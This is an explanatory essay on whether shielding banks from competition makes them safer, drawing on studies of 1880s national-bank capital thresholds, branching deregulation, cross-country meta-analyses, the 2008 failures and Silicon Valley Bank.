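The law used the most recent census, so the capital requirement in a growing town stayed the same for ten years and then doubled when a new count put the town over the population threshold. The increase applied only to new banks, and a bank that had opened with $50,000 could keep operating with that amount however large the town became. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, so its existing banks gained protection from new competitors in the 1880s without having to raise more capital. If established banks behaved differently above and below the threshold, a higher capital requirement could not be the reason.

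National banks at the time could have only one office, which kept competition local. There was no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to troubled banks, so underpriced insurance or the hope of a rescue could not explain any difference in risk.

Carlson and colleagues digitised the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904, more than 110,000 in all. They studied towns that already had a national bank and had fewer than 6,000 people at the previous census. Almost all had only one or two national banks, so one new bank would have made a large difference. Of about 1,700 towns, nearly 300 passed 6,000 in 1870, 1880 or 1890. They used regression discontinuity, which fits one line to the towns below 6,000 and another to the towns above it, and measures the gap between the two lines at 6,000.

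The method works only if towns just above and just below the line are otherwise alike. In the 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues compared towns of 5,000 to 6,000 people with towns of 6,000 to 7,000. The two groups had similar numbers of banks, past growth in population and lending, and access to railways, although the larger towns were in counties with fewer farms. The number of towns just above 6,000 was not unusually high, which it might have been if bankers had persuaded census takers to inflate the count. When the researchers repeated the test with the line at other populations, the effect on entry disappeared.

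The table shows the estimated effect, over the next ten years, of being just above the line. The published figures are those reproduced in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023; updated 2024).

| Outcome | Sample average | 2019 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.25–0.3 fewer | 0.21–0.27 fewer |
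| Growth of established banks' loans | 27% | 13–15 points lower | 12–15 points lower |
| Share of established banks that failed | 4% | About 5 points lower | About 8 points lower |
| Share holding a lot of property seized from borrowers | 7% | About 7 points lower | About 8 points lower |

Founders who lacked $100,000 could have applied for a state charter instead, since states often required less capital. But noticeably more state banks did not open above the threshold. Lending also grew more slowly above the threshold in a few states where state charters were hard to get, though that estimate is less precise.

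The rule also affected the size of new banks, and the data can't separate this effect from that of reduced entry. Established banks above the line were less likely to face a new rival, but any that did open was likely to be larger because it had more capital. Carlson and colleagues think the lower chance of entry mattered more, because some of the newcomers below the line were large too.

### How can failures fall by more than the average?

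The estimated 8-percentage-point reduction in bank failures is the gap between the two fitted lines at a population of 6,000. It can exceed the 4 percent average failure rate because that average covers the whole sample, and more than 60 percent of the observations come from towns with fewer than 3,600 people. For the estimate to make sense, at least 8 percent of banks just below the 6,000 cutoff must have failed within ten years, about twice the average, and hardly any just above it. In the 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues described a similar but smaller contrast, with a failure rate of more than 5 percent just below the cutoff and close to zero just above.

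Few banks failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The main published estimate uses 858 observations of banks below the line and 267 above it. At the average failure rate, that would be about 34 failures below and 11 above, so a few more or fewer would change the result a good deal. The reported significance levels imply a plausible range of roughly 3 to 13 points. The estimate has also grown, from about 5 points in 2019 to 6 in slides Carlson and colleagues presented in December 2020, and then to 8. It is much safer to conclude that protection reduced failures near the line than to rely on any of these numbers.

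Established banks above the line showed other signs of caution. They were less likely to hold property they had seized from borrowers who didn't repay, which suggests they had made safer loans. They also ended the decade with more equity, though the published estimate of the difference is only weakly significant. It is about 3 percent of assets, compared with 4 or 5 percent in the draft.

### Did the results survive a second look?

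Calef and colleagues used the published code and data to reproduce nearly every number. The one discrepancy was small, came from a coding error, and affected only the manufacturing results. Several results weakened when they changed some of the choices behind the estimates.

Carlson and colleagues had replaced extreme values with less extreme ones to limit their influence. Calef and colleagues instead dropped the 2 percent of banks whose loans had grown or shrunk the most. The gap in loan growth fell to between 7 and 10 points, and most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. It isn't obvious which treatment is better, because a bank that doubled its loans to keep a rival out is an extreme value but also an example of what the study was looking for.

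Adding controls for local farming and manufacturing reduced the gap in entry to between 0.13 and 0.21 banks per town, and most of those estimates were no longer statistically significant. This is partly because the procedure then used a narrower range of towns, in one case 192 towns below the line instead of 648. Controls also matter less in this design than in an ordinary comparison, because towns close to the line should already be similar.

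In the least reassuring check, Calef and colleagues plotted only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves instead of straight lines, and the gap in entry reversed. Curves fitted to about 200 towns on one side of the 6,000-person cutoff and 120 on the other can bend sharply to follow the few towns nearest it, so the reversal doesn't overturn the result. But it does show that the result depends on towns some way from the cutoff, and on the assumption that entry changes fairly smoothly with population.

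The estimate for failures was reproduced but not put through the same checks. It is the most important result for the charter value hypothesis and depends on few events, so it would be worth testing further.

### Banks reacted before anyone entered

Established banks reacted to the rule even in towns where no new bank opened during the decade. In those towns, the loans of banks above the line grew about 14 to 18 points less than those of banks below it. Carlson and colleagues also followed lending year by year around the 1880 census. Lending growth in towns that had crossed the line slowed almost as soon as the new population figures were known, although any effect on entry would have taken years to build up.

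If looking only at towns without new banks biased the comparison, it probably did so in the direction opposite to the observed result. Opening a bank was cheap below the line, so a town there that attracted no new banks was probably a poor prospect. Above the line, the higher cost could have kept new banks out of even a promising town. Loans should therefore have grown faster above the line, but they grew more slowly.

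Carlson and colleagues explain the early reaction as an attempt to keep rivals out. The only bank in a town of 5,900 can discourage a newcomer by lending to every merchant who might otherwise become the newcomer's first customer. In a town of 6,100, the bank has less need to do this, so it can be choosier about borrowers. Carlson and colleagues compare this with Goolsbee and Syverson's finding that airlines set fares partly to deter rivals from entering.

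Charter value could also produce an early reaction, because it falls as soon as owners expect a competitor. The figures in the 2019 draft allow a rough estimate of the fall. About 0.35 new banks per town opened in the next ten years just below the line and 0.1 just above it, so the chance of a new bank opening was roughly 3.5 percent a year below the line and 1 percent above it. Suppose a bank alone in its town earns a rent of 1 a year, a competitor would halve that rent, and owners value next year's dollar at 90 cents. If the bank is always careful, its charter is worth 8.8 below the line and 9.6 above it. If a competitor would eliminate the rent, the values are 7.6 and 9.2.

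These differences are modest compared with the rise in the failure rate from near zero to 8 percent. They could be enough to explain it if many banks were close to the point where gambling starts to pay, as in Suarez's model. Otherwise, some of the extra risk probably came from lending to keep rivals out.

The usual explanation, that owners take risks because depositors bear the losses, also fits this period poorly. Banks in towns near the line had equity worth about 34 percent of their assets, compared with 6 percent for a typical bank holding company a century later. If a bank failed, its shareholders could also have to pay in an additional amount equal to the book value of their shares. The original capital was about 28 percent of assets, so on paper a bank could lose more than 60 percent of its assets before depositors lost anything. A less valuable charter could still make owners more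 willing to risk failure, but they would have borne most of the losses.

Tight restrictions on entry would reduce risk under either explanation. But if banks take risks to deter rivals, a bank with very large rents might lend the most recklessly when a rival threatens those rents. A government that made entry a little easier could then make established banks riskier even if no new bank opened.

### What protection cost the towns

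Cautious banks turned away some borrowers who would have repaid. For a hypothetical hundred towns just above the line, with 160 national banks holding about $220,000 of loans each, the published estimates imply that protection would have prevented about 13 bank failures in ten years. It would also have reduced the established banks' lending by $4 million to $5 million, from about $35 million, and kept out more than 20 new banks.

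Carlson and colleagues looked for effects on local economies in the next census. In the published version, counties whose towns had crossed the line produced about $9 to $12 less farm output per person than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of $63. They also had fewer farms per person. After the 1880 and 1890 censuses, they had about a quarter less manufacturing capital per person, but manufacturing output was not detectably lower.

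The farm estimate looks too large for lending alone to explain. A county near the line had about 3,000 farms and, judging by the average number of farms per person, around 35,000 people. A shortfall of $10 per person would total $350,000 a year. The established banks in a typical town lent only about $50,000 less, and the missing newcomers might have lent a similar amount, so each dollar of missing loans would have to account for more than three dollars of farm output every year. Such a large effect is even harder to believe because the census figures cover whole counties, which often included other towns with banks.

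Calef and colleagues' estimate for farm output shrank when they dropped extreme values but grew when they adjusted for earlier output. The loss of lending is therefore better established than the loss of growth. Still, ten years of reduced credit would probably do some harm to a town's farms and shops.

Because depositors bore so little of the risk, it is hard to say whether protecting banks from competition did more good than harm. A town might have been better off with easier credit, even if it was somewhat more likely to lose a bank. The answer could be different today, when owners provide a far smaller share of a bank's funds and an insurer bears more of the loss.

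### When states let banks branch

States lifted their limits on branching and on out-of-state owners at different times between 1978 and 1992. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1997) used these differences in timing to compare each state's banks before and after its rules changed, adjusting for permanent differences between states and for the national business cycle. The table shows the paper's estimates of what the average state would have looked like over this period under each set of rules.

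| Measure | Both restricted | Statewide branching only | Branching and interstate banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans written off each year | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Operating costs as a share of assets | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Interest earned on loans | 11.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

Statewide branching halved loan losses, and most of the savings went to borrowers. State economies also grew faster afterwards, which fits the view that the old limits had been costly. The further gains from interstate banking are doubtful, because they were no longer statistically significant once Jayaratne and Strahan also adjusted for each state's economic cycle.

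Boyd and de Nicoló predicted that competition would make borrowers safer by reducing what they pay, and both loan rates and losses fell after the branching rules changed. But the average loan rate fell by only about 3 percent of its level, while losses fell by half. In the earlier example of their model, defaults fall in proportion to the loan rate, so cheaper loans would explain only a small part of the drop in losses.

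Jayaratne and Strahan attribute much of the fall in loan losses to selection. Branching limits had capped the size of well-run banks, and when the limits ended, those banks grew at the expense of worse ones. Suppose a bank that writes off 0.5 percent of its loans takes over the customers of one that writes off 2 percent. If it applies its own standards to them, total losses fall even though it has not changed how it lends.

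The reforms also didn't clearly make banks less profitable. Costs fell by more than loan rates, and Jayaratne and Strahan report that profits rose slightly, if they changed at all. Keeley, however, had found that relaxing in-state limits tended to lower q, at least among large companies in earlier years. If the later reforms didn't reduce rents, the charter value hypothesis gives no reason to expect more risk. In that case, the drop in loan losses contradicts the claim that branching reform was dangerous, but it doesn't show what happens when owners lose their rents.

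### Why branching is a poor test of entry

A branching law changes who may own a bank as well as how many banks compete. Jayaratne and Strahan dated each reform by when the state let banks branch through mergers and acquisitions, which do not add competitors. They also cite evidence that local markets remained about as concentrated as before, even as large companies came to hold more of the nation's deposits.

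The chance of a takeover can make managers more careful, because a badly run bank becomes a target. Research by Hubbard and Palia, cited by Jayaratne and Strahan, found that after interstate banking began, managers' pay depended more on performance and chief executives lost their jobs more often. A new local bank would also put pressure on a lazy manager, but it couldn't buy the bank and replace him.

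Branching also spreads risk. Suppose each town has a one-in-ten chance per decade of a slump that destroys 16 percent of the loans made there, and a bank can survive losses of 10 percent. A bank that lends in only one town has a one-in-ten chance of failing each decade. A bank that lends equally in two towns loses 8 percent if one of them has a slump, so it fails only if both do. If slumps in the two towns are independent, the chance of that is one in a hundred, even though the bank's borrowers are no safer and its average losses are the same.

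Diversification makes bank failures a misleading measure of how competition affected banks' caution, but it can't directly explain the drop in loan losses. Jayaratne and Strahan added up the losses of all banks in a state, and moving the same loans between banks leaves that total unchanged. Takeovers are the more likely explanation for the drop.

As Carlson and colleagues summarise it, *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) examined the same wave of reforms but reached the opposite conclusion, that banks facing a greater threat of entry took more risk. The study combined the timing of the reforms with the distance between states. This allows a finer comparison than one between whole states, because a bank near a state whose banks have just gained the right to enter should feel more pressure than a bank far away.

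Both studies could be right, because loan losses can fall across a state as better banks expand, even while the banks that fear losing business to them take more risk. Comparing banks by their distance from new rivals still leaves a problem, though, because states often opened their markets only to states that did the same. A bank close to its new rivals was therefore often also well placed to expand into their territory, where it could diversify or buy other banks. These banks also had insured deposits, unlike the national banks of the 1880s, so the same loss of charter value might have affected their behaviour more.

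### Branching and the Great Depression

Before the Depression, states that allowed branching had lower rates of bank failure, but studies of individual banks found that those with branches were more likely to fail. If branching protected banks mainly by spreading their risks, the banks with branches should have been safer.

Carlson and Mitchener propose in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* (2005) that branching helped stability mainly through competition. Using data on national banks from the 1920s and 1930s, they found that this competition forced weak banks out. In a hypothetical state with 80 sound banks, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a depression, and 20 weak ones, each with a 50 percent chance, an average of 18 of the 100 would fail. If competition from branches had already driven 15 of the weak banks to sell or close, the expected failure rate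 among the remaining 85 would be about 12 percent, even though none of them had become safer.

In *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline* (2009), Carlson and Mitchener found that when a large, diversified bank entered a market, established banks either left or became more efficient, which made them more likely to survive a severe shock. This is what the managerial slack argument predicts. Berger and Hannan (1998) found fewer failures in monopolistic markets but attributed them to weak discipline, so a low failure rate doesn't prove that protected banks are well run.

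Entry may have had a different effect in the towns of the 1880s because the newcomers were a different kind of bank. A national bank that opened in a town of 5,900 was usually small and had a single office. It could take some of the established bank's customers, but it could not spread its risks over many towns or buy weak banks elsewhere and run them as branches. The entrants that strengthened banking in the 1920s and 1930s were large banks with many offices. A regulator would learn more from the nineteenth-century towns when deciding whether to charter one more small bank, and more from the branching reforms when deciding whether to let a well-run bank expand across a state.

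## Does the link hold in other countries and in recent decades?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States before the mid-1990s. Researchers have since tested the charter value hypothesis on banks in dozens of countries and through the 2008 crisis. On average they find almost no link between competition and stability, but results vary widely by country. In the United States, the link between charter value and safety seems to have reversed, as banks with more valuable charters have been riskier since 1995.

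### An average close to zero

Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. The studies measured competition and stability in many different units, so Zigraiova and Havranek converted each estimate into a partial correlation. This number runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two things move together after adjusting for other influences. It comes from an estimate's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) and its degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of observations:

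partial correlation = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

A positive value means more competition goes with more stability. The average was −0.001, with a plausible range of −0.025 to 0.023. By a common rule of thumb in economics, even a small effect would be at least 0.07.

An average like this can mislead if researchers leave unwelcome results unpublished. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true value, so if most fall on one side, researchers have probably left out results on the other. Zigraiova and Havranek found a moderate bias towards results showing that competition is harmful. Correcting for it raised the average to between 0.005 and 0.09, depending on the method. The corrected average is still close to zero, but slightly less favourable to the charter value hypothesis.

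Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) repeated the analysis in *Another Look at “Bank Competition and Financial Stability”*, recoding the original 31 studies by hand and adding 762 estimates from 35 studies that the first analysis had left out. The average for the combined sample was again −0.001, and the effect was also negligible in the new studies alone. The estimated publication bias was about as large as before, but the evidence for it was weaker, with only one of six estimates statistically significant.

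Zigraiova and Havranek reported 13 patterns to explain why studies disagree, such as a more favourable effect of competition in developed countries, but Bandaranayake and colleagues could confirm only two. Even when they recoded the original 31 studies and matched 95 percent of the first team's entries, they reproduced only six of the 13 patterns. One of the two confirmed patterns is that studies tend to reach conclusions more favourable to competition when they measure it with the H-statistic, which is based on how much a bank's revenue rises when its costs do.

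The average therefore describes the literature well, but it is weaker evidence about how banks behave. A typical study in the original 31 covered about ten years, from the mid-to-late 1990s to the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. Gan found that Texas thrifts with lower charter value took more risk during the property crash, but found no significant relation in other years. If charter value matters mainly when banks are under stress, studies of calm years will tend to miss its effect. Many of the studies also compare places that differ in much more than competition, and averaging their results doesn't remove any bias they share.

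The studies also measure different things. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011) point out in *Bank competition and stability* that earlier cross-country research had linked fewer crises to both concentrated banking systems and competitive ones. Both findings can be true, because a country's five large banks may compete fiercely with each other, and hundreds of small banks may each have a monopoly in their own town.

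### Strong effects in some countries

Beck and colleagues looked for differences between countries instead of a single average. They used accounts from banks in 79 countries between 1994 and 2009, and measured each bank's market power by its Lerner index, which is the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price. They measured soundness by the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

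A bank with a 1 percent return on assets, capital equal to 9 percent of assets, and a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percent has a Z-score of 20. Its return would have to fall by 20 standard deviations to use up its capital.

Across the whole sample, banks with more market power were sounder. A fall of one standard deviation in the Lerner index, which measures market power, was associated with a fall of almost 25 percent in the Z-score, which measures soundness. But when Beck and colleagues estimated the relation separately for each country, the results ranged from significantly negative to more than three times the average. The same loss of market power was associated with a fall in the Z-score of about a fifth in the average country, and the fall would be about half in the country with the strongest link.

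Some of this variation fits the theory. The link was more than twice as strong in countries with very generous deposit insurance as in countries with very limited insurance. Insured depositors don't demand higher interest from riskier banks, so a valuable charter matters more as a restraint on risk. The link was also stronger where banks earned their income in similar ways. Governments may find it hard to close many failing banks at once, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their rivals.

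The link was more than 50 percent stronger where capital rules were strict than where they were lax. The theory predicts the opposite, because strict rules should limit gambling and so make charter value matter less. However, the index of capital rules recorded what counted as capital and whether officials checked its source, so it may be a poor guide to how much capital banks actually had.

A high Z-score can also reflect wide margins rather than careful lending. Banks with more market power had higher and steadier profits and more capital, all of which raise the Z-score. But Beck and colleagues found no significant relation between market power and the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Bad loans reduce a bank's earnings and therefore its Lerner index, so banks with more market power should have appeared to have fewer bad loans even if they lent no more carefully. The lack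 of a relation is therefore mild evidence against the idea that these banks chose safer borrowers. They may just have had more money to absorb losses.

Rules that restrict banks don't always make their charters more valuable. In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulation had less valuable charters and took more risk. This supports the hypothesis's claim that owners with less to lose are less careful. But it also means that restrictions can reduce charter value, for example if they keep banks out of profitable business as well as keeping out competitors.

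### Spain

Studying a single country avoids comparing banks under different laws. Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, used Spanish banking data to test Martinez-Miera and Repullo's prediction that the relation between competition and risk is curved. They found a curved relation when they measured competition by the concentration of the loan and deposit markets. An earlier version of the paper, *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?*, found that standard measures of concentration did not affect risk, so the result seems to depend on how the researchers set up the test.

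When Jimenez and colleagues measured Spanish banks' market power directly with Lerner indices, they found support for the charter value hypothesis, but only in the loan market. Boyd and de Nicoló had expected protection from competition to do harm in that market, because higher loan rates would lead borrowers to take more risk. In Spain, any such effect seems to have been weaker than whatever made banks with power over borrowers safer. The study found no comparable benefit from market power over depositors, even though low-interest deposits are one of the main sources of charter value.

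### The American banks that failed after 2008

In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Evidence from the Financial Crisis* (2016), Akins, Li, Ng and Rusticus tested the link using bank failures instead of accounting ratios. They asked whether banks that already faced less competition before the crisis coped better with the same shock. They could not use changes in the law, because the last barriers to interstate banking had disappeared too long before the crisis to explain differences in competition.

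Akins and colleagues followed 7,351 commercial banks. Between 2008 and 2010, regulators closed 264 of them and issued 632 formal orders to correct serious weaknesses. The researchers measured competition in each state by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of the banks and thrifts there. The index is 0.25 with four equal competitors and 0.01 with a hundred. For a bank that operated in several states, they averaged the state indexes, weighted by its deposits in each state.

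The table shows their results for banks in markets one standard deviation more concentrated than average. The change in the odds of failure is calculated from their estimates.

| Measure | All banks | Difference with less competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between loan and deposit rates, 2007 | 4.8% | 0.11 points higher |
| Return on assets, 2007 | 1.1% | 0.04 points higher |
| Capital as a share of assets, 2007 | 10.4% | 0.27 points higher |
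| Share of assets that regulators gave the full risk weight, 2007 | 57% | 1 point higher |
| Failed in 2008–10 | 3.6% | Odds about 25% higher |

The banks that faced less competition held more capital, as the charter value hypothesis predicts, but they also held riskier assets. The extra capital did not make up for the extra risk, so they failed more often. Among the theories that predict fewer failures under competition, Boyd and de Nicoló's fits these results best, because the protected banks charged more for loans.

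These figures also show that we can learn little about failures from a small partial correlation. On the scale that Zigraiova and Havranek used, the failure estimate is only about 0.05, too weak to count as even a small effect. Yet it means that the failure rate would rise from 3.6 percent to about 4.5 percent. When few banks fail, most of the variation in which banks fail has other causes, so even a difference that would matter to a deposit insurer produces a low correlation.

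The study's weakness is that concentrated states may have had worse crises for other reasons. In Nevada, the five largest institutions held 76 percent of deposits in 2006, and 8 of 27 banks failed. In Iowa, the five largest held 29 percent, and none of 370 banks failed. But house prices in Nevada doubled between 2001 and 2006 and then fell by almost half, while Iowa had neither a large boom nor a crash. The main estimates adjust for each bank's size, loan mix, uninsured deposits and regulator, but not for local house prices. Most banks operated in a single state, so the sample has thousands of banks but only about fifty distinct levels of competition.

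The same problem could have made competition look dangerous in the Texas study. After 2008, it would have made competition look safe, because some states with few large competitors had the worst crash. Concentrated states did not account for all the failures, since 117 of the 264 were in Georgia, Illinois and Florida, none of which was more concentrated than the average state.

Akins and colleagues argue that weak competition helped cause the housing boom. In states where the five largest institutions held 10 percentage points more of the market, house prices rose about 9 points more between 2001 and 2006 and then fell about 2 points more by 2010. Lenders in these states also rejected fewer mortgage applications, and the difference was greatest for borrowers who wanted the largest loans relative to their income. If easy lending in concentrated markets drove up prices, adjusting for house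 prices would hide part of the harm from weak competition. But the price comparison covers only the 50 states and Washington, DC, and lenders may have approved more loans because prices were already rising.

### When valuable charters went with more risk

The 2008 study measured competition directly. De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, instead used Keeley's measure, Tobin's q, and found the opposite result. In a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a higher q predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò therefore rejects the charter value hypothesis.

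De Nicolò also looked at two sources of charter value. Pricing power lets a bank charge more for loans or pay less for deposits than a competitive bank would, and government guarantees let it borrow more cheaply. Banks that gained more from either source tended to have higher charter values and higher operating costs, which suggests that banks with easy profits waste some of them.

An earlier version by De Nicolò and Zotova (2022), *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, explains how to estimate rents like these. For loans, they first worked out the interest rate that would just cover expected losses. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3 percent, 2 percent of loans default, and the bank loses 45 cents of each dollar lent to a borrower who defaults. The break-even rate is then

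(1.03 − 0.02 × 0.55) / 0.98 − 1 = 4.0 percent

If the bank charges 6 percent, its rent is about 2 cents per dollar lent. For deposits, the rent is the gap between the risk-free rate and what the bank pays, or zero if the bank pays more than that rate. For guarantees, they estimated what a fair insurer would charge to cover the bank's debts and counted the unpaid premium as a gain to the bank.

That version covered 1,136 listed banks in the United States, Europe and Asia from 1985 to 2017. It found that a higher q predicted more risk only among banks with a q above about 1. This threshold may explain much of the conflict with the results for 1986–94. Many banks had a q below 1 in those years, and a higher q among them probably meant fewer hidden bad loans. Once most banks were above 1, differences in q reflected rents and expected growth more.

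De Nicolò found that high-q banks had a higher risk of insolvency, so their charters did not fully make up for their lower capital. Suppose one bank has $5 of book capital for every $100 of assets and a q of 1.05, and another has $10 of book capital for every $100 of assets and a q of 1. Both have shares worth $10, because the first bank's charter adds $5. If the charter fully replaced the missing capital, the two banks would be equally likely to become insolvent, and the first bank's lower capital would be harmless.

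Furlong and Kwan attributed the weaker link after about 1995 to banks' higher capital, but that can't explain a reversal. Easier borrowing is a more plausible reason because, as Martynova and colleagues argued, it lets a profitable bank gamble on a larger scale. An earlier version of their paper, *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, adds that the effect is stronger where the law protects creditors well and when the bank can use cheap senior funding such as repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities.

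Some of the relation may also exist because risk raises q. Expected rescues raise the value of a risky bank's shares, and investors may reward risk for other reasons too. In data for 2007 and 2013, Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found that the market rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American institutions. De Nicolò used q to predict later risk, which rules out the simplest form of this problem, but investors could still have bid up a bank's shares because they expected it to take profitable risks the following year.

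De Nicolò's theoretical results count less strongly against the hypothesis than the data do. In the standard models, owners with more to lose still have a reason to be careful, but banks with more valuable charters aren't necessarily safer once owners, managers and competitors have all responded. De Nicolò and Zotova had found that in two such models, charter value would reduce risk overall only if rents were unrealistically high. In their model of a whole industry, in which banks can enter and leave, less competition made banks riskier.

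*Franchise Value Matters* (2023) counts charter value among the drivers of bank risk-taking since Basel III, the stricter capital and liquidity rules that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. This doesn't necessarily conflict with De Nicolò, because charter value would also be a driver if it encouraged risk. Separate results for these years are useful because De Nicolò's sample combines them with the lightly regulated years before 2008, when banks probably had stronger incentives to borrow and gamble.

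### Silicon Valley Bank and the value of cheap deposits

At the end of 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's shares were worth about three times their book value, so by the usual measure it had a valuable charter. Fifteen months later it failed, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Much of its charter value came from its deposit franchise, which is the value a bank gets from paying low interest rates on deposits. That value grows when market interest rates rise and disappears if depositors leave.

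Suppose a bank pays depositors 40 percent of the market interest rate, r, and spends 1.2 cents a year per dollar of deposits on branches and services. If 10 percent of deposits leave each year, the deposit franchise is worth

deposits × (0.6r − 0.012) / (r + 0.10)

If the bank has $90 million of deposits, its deposit business is worth nothing at a market rate of 2 percent, because the interest it saves only covers the cost of its branches. The business is worth $7.7 million at 4 percent and $10.8 million at 5 percent. Rising rates increased the value of American banks' deposit business in the same way, to an estimated $1.7 trillion in 2023.

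A bank with such deposits has a good reason to hold long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise and gain when they fall. Suppose the bank has $100 million of assets, with $70 million in ten-year bonds paying 2 percent and the rest in short-term loans. When the market rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, the bonds lose about $11.4 million, leaving the bank with assets worth $88.6 million, $1.4 million less than it owes. But if depositors stay, the $7.7 million deposit franchise more than covers the gap, and the bank can meet its obligations.

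If depositors leave, the bank loses that value. It has to repay them in full by selling bonds at the lower price, and it can no longer earn a margin on their money. In this example, the bank becomes insolvent if more than about four-fifths of deposits leave. At a bank where half the deposits are uninsured, enough of the franchise would remain to cover the loss even if every uninsured depositor left. More than 90 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so each of its large depositors had a reason to leave if the others did, even if the bank would have survived had they all stayed.

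Higher interest rates therefore both raise the bank's charter value and make a run more dangerous. At a market rate of 2 percent, the bank in the example could have repaid every depositor and had $10 million left. At 4 percent, it is solvent only because of profits it hasn't earned yet.

Runs of this kind don't seem to explain most bank failures. *Bank Failures* (2026) finds that weak finances predicted failures in American history, and that creditors of failed banks recovered only 75 percent of what they were owed on average. Recoveries were low even at banks that had a run before they failed. The bank in the example could pay its depositors more than 98 percent by selling its assets at market prices. Most of the historical banks were therefore probably insolvent already, unless closing them destroyed a great deal of value. The study is less clear about weak but solvent banks, which can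 include banks that depend on their deposit franchise.

It is doubtful whether a deposit franchise makes owners more cautious. They have something to lose, and the San Francisco Fed's 2024 letter presents the bank franchise as a stabilising force. But the Spanish study found support for the charter value hypothesis only in the loan market. De Nicolò and Zotova counted cheap deposits among the rents that raised q, and found that a higher q predicted more risk above the threshold. Neither study isolates the deposit franchise well enough to settle the question.

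The deterrent would also be badly timed. When interest rates are close to zero, the deposit franchise gives owners little reason to avoid risky investments, and this is also when a bank is most likely to buy long-term bonds at low yields. By the time rates rise and the franchise becomes valuable, the bank may already hold the bonds that could ruin it.

Regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including the uninsured ones, but not its shareholders. The shareholders lost the charter, as the theory requires for the deterrent to work. The rescue may have made depositors at other banks less likely to run, and so made those banks' charters more secure. But it gave large depositors less reason to ask how a bank invests their money, and fear of losing those depositors is one thing that might make a bank with a deposit franchise careful.

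## Is limiting entry a good way to make banks safe?

Limiting entry is probably not a good way to make banks safe if regulators can require enough capital and close failing banks early. Evidence from small American towns in the 1880s suggests that entry limits can make a bank's owners more careful. But customers pay for that care every year, and the protected banks can still compete recklessly with one another. Entry limits also give the owners a strong reason to lobby for more protection.

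| Tool | Who pays | What it does to the owners' stake | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry limits | Depositors, borrowers and would-be founders | Raises charter value | Protected banks can still outbid each other; failed banks are hard to replace |
| Deposit-rate ceilings | Depositors | Raises charter value | Savers leave when market rates rise |
| Capital requirements | Shareholders, or customers if banks pass on the cost | Puts more of the owners' money at risk, but may lower charter value | Banks move assets to places the rule doesn't cover |
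| Risk-based insurance premiums | Risky banks | Shrinks the prize from gambling | The insurer misjudges the risk |
| Early closure | Owners of failing banks | Makes the loss of the charter more certain | Accounts hide losses until it is too late |

### Can a capital requirement backfire?

Capital requirements make owners bear more of the loss if a gamble fails. Hellmann and colleagues point out that these requirements also lower the value of the bank's charter, which gives owners less reason to protect it. Shareholders expect a higher return than the bank's loans earn, so extra capital reduces its profit in every future year.

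Suppose a bank pays 2.8 percent on $100 of deposits. It can make safe loans that earn 6 percent, or gamble on loans that earn 13 percent nine times in ten and otherwise lose everything. Its shareholders require a 10 percent return on their capital and value a dollar of next year's profit at 95 cents. The table shows what the bank is worth to them after subtracting the cost of capital.

| Policy | Deposit rate | Value if careful | Value if it always gambles |
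|---|---|---|---|
| No capital | 2.8% | $64.0 | $63.3 |
| $10 of capital | 2.8% | $56.0 | $57.6 |
| $10 of capital, with depositors bearing the cost | 2.4% | $64.0 | $60.1 |
| No capital, with a ceiling on deposit rates | 2.4% | $72.0 | $65.8 |

In the second row, the capital requirement leads a careful bank to gamble. It cuts the yearly profit from safe loans from $3.20 to $2.80, which lowers the value of the charter by $8. It also reduces the gain from gambling, but by less than $6.

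Extra capital can turn a careful bank into a gambler only if the bank's owners are patient. In the example, they have to value next year's dollar at more than about 91 cents. Investors who require 10 percent a year would normally value it at slightly less than that. If owners discount future profits at the same rate they require on capital, the model's formula implies that extra capital never has this effect, as long as depositors earn some interest. Capital therefore has to cost more than the owners' ordinary discount rate. It might cost that much if the bank has to sell new shares cheaply, which dilutes its existing owners. But shareholders might also accept a lower return from a bank with more capital because its shares are safer, and the model leaves this out.

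Repullo replied in 2004 that capital requirements can be enough. In his model every bank faces the same requirement, so they all lower their deposit rates until depositors bear the whole cost. Each bank's margin and charter value stay the same, so only the first effect of capital remains, as in the third row of the table. Repullo also finds that a requirement on risky assets alone would work without lowering deposit rates, because careful banks wouldn't have to meet it. That assumes regulators can tell which assets are risky.

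The two sides differ over what happens to deposit rates when capital goes up. Hellmann and colleagues show that capital can backfire, but they hold the deposit rate fixed. Under their formula for the rate that competing banks would choose, depositors in the example would bear about 97 percent of the cost of the added capital. Their model therefore comes close to Repullo's result once rates can adjust. Repullo's argument is weaker where savers have a good alternative to banks, as they did once money market funds appeared, because a bank that lowers its rate loses deposits.

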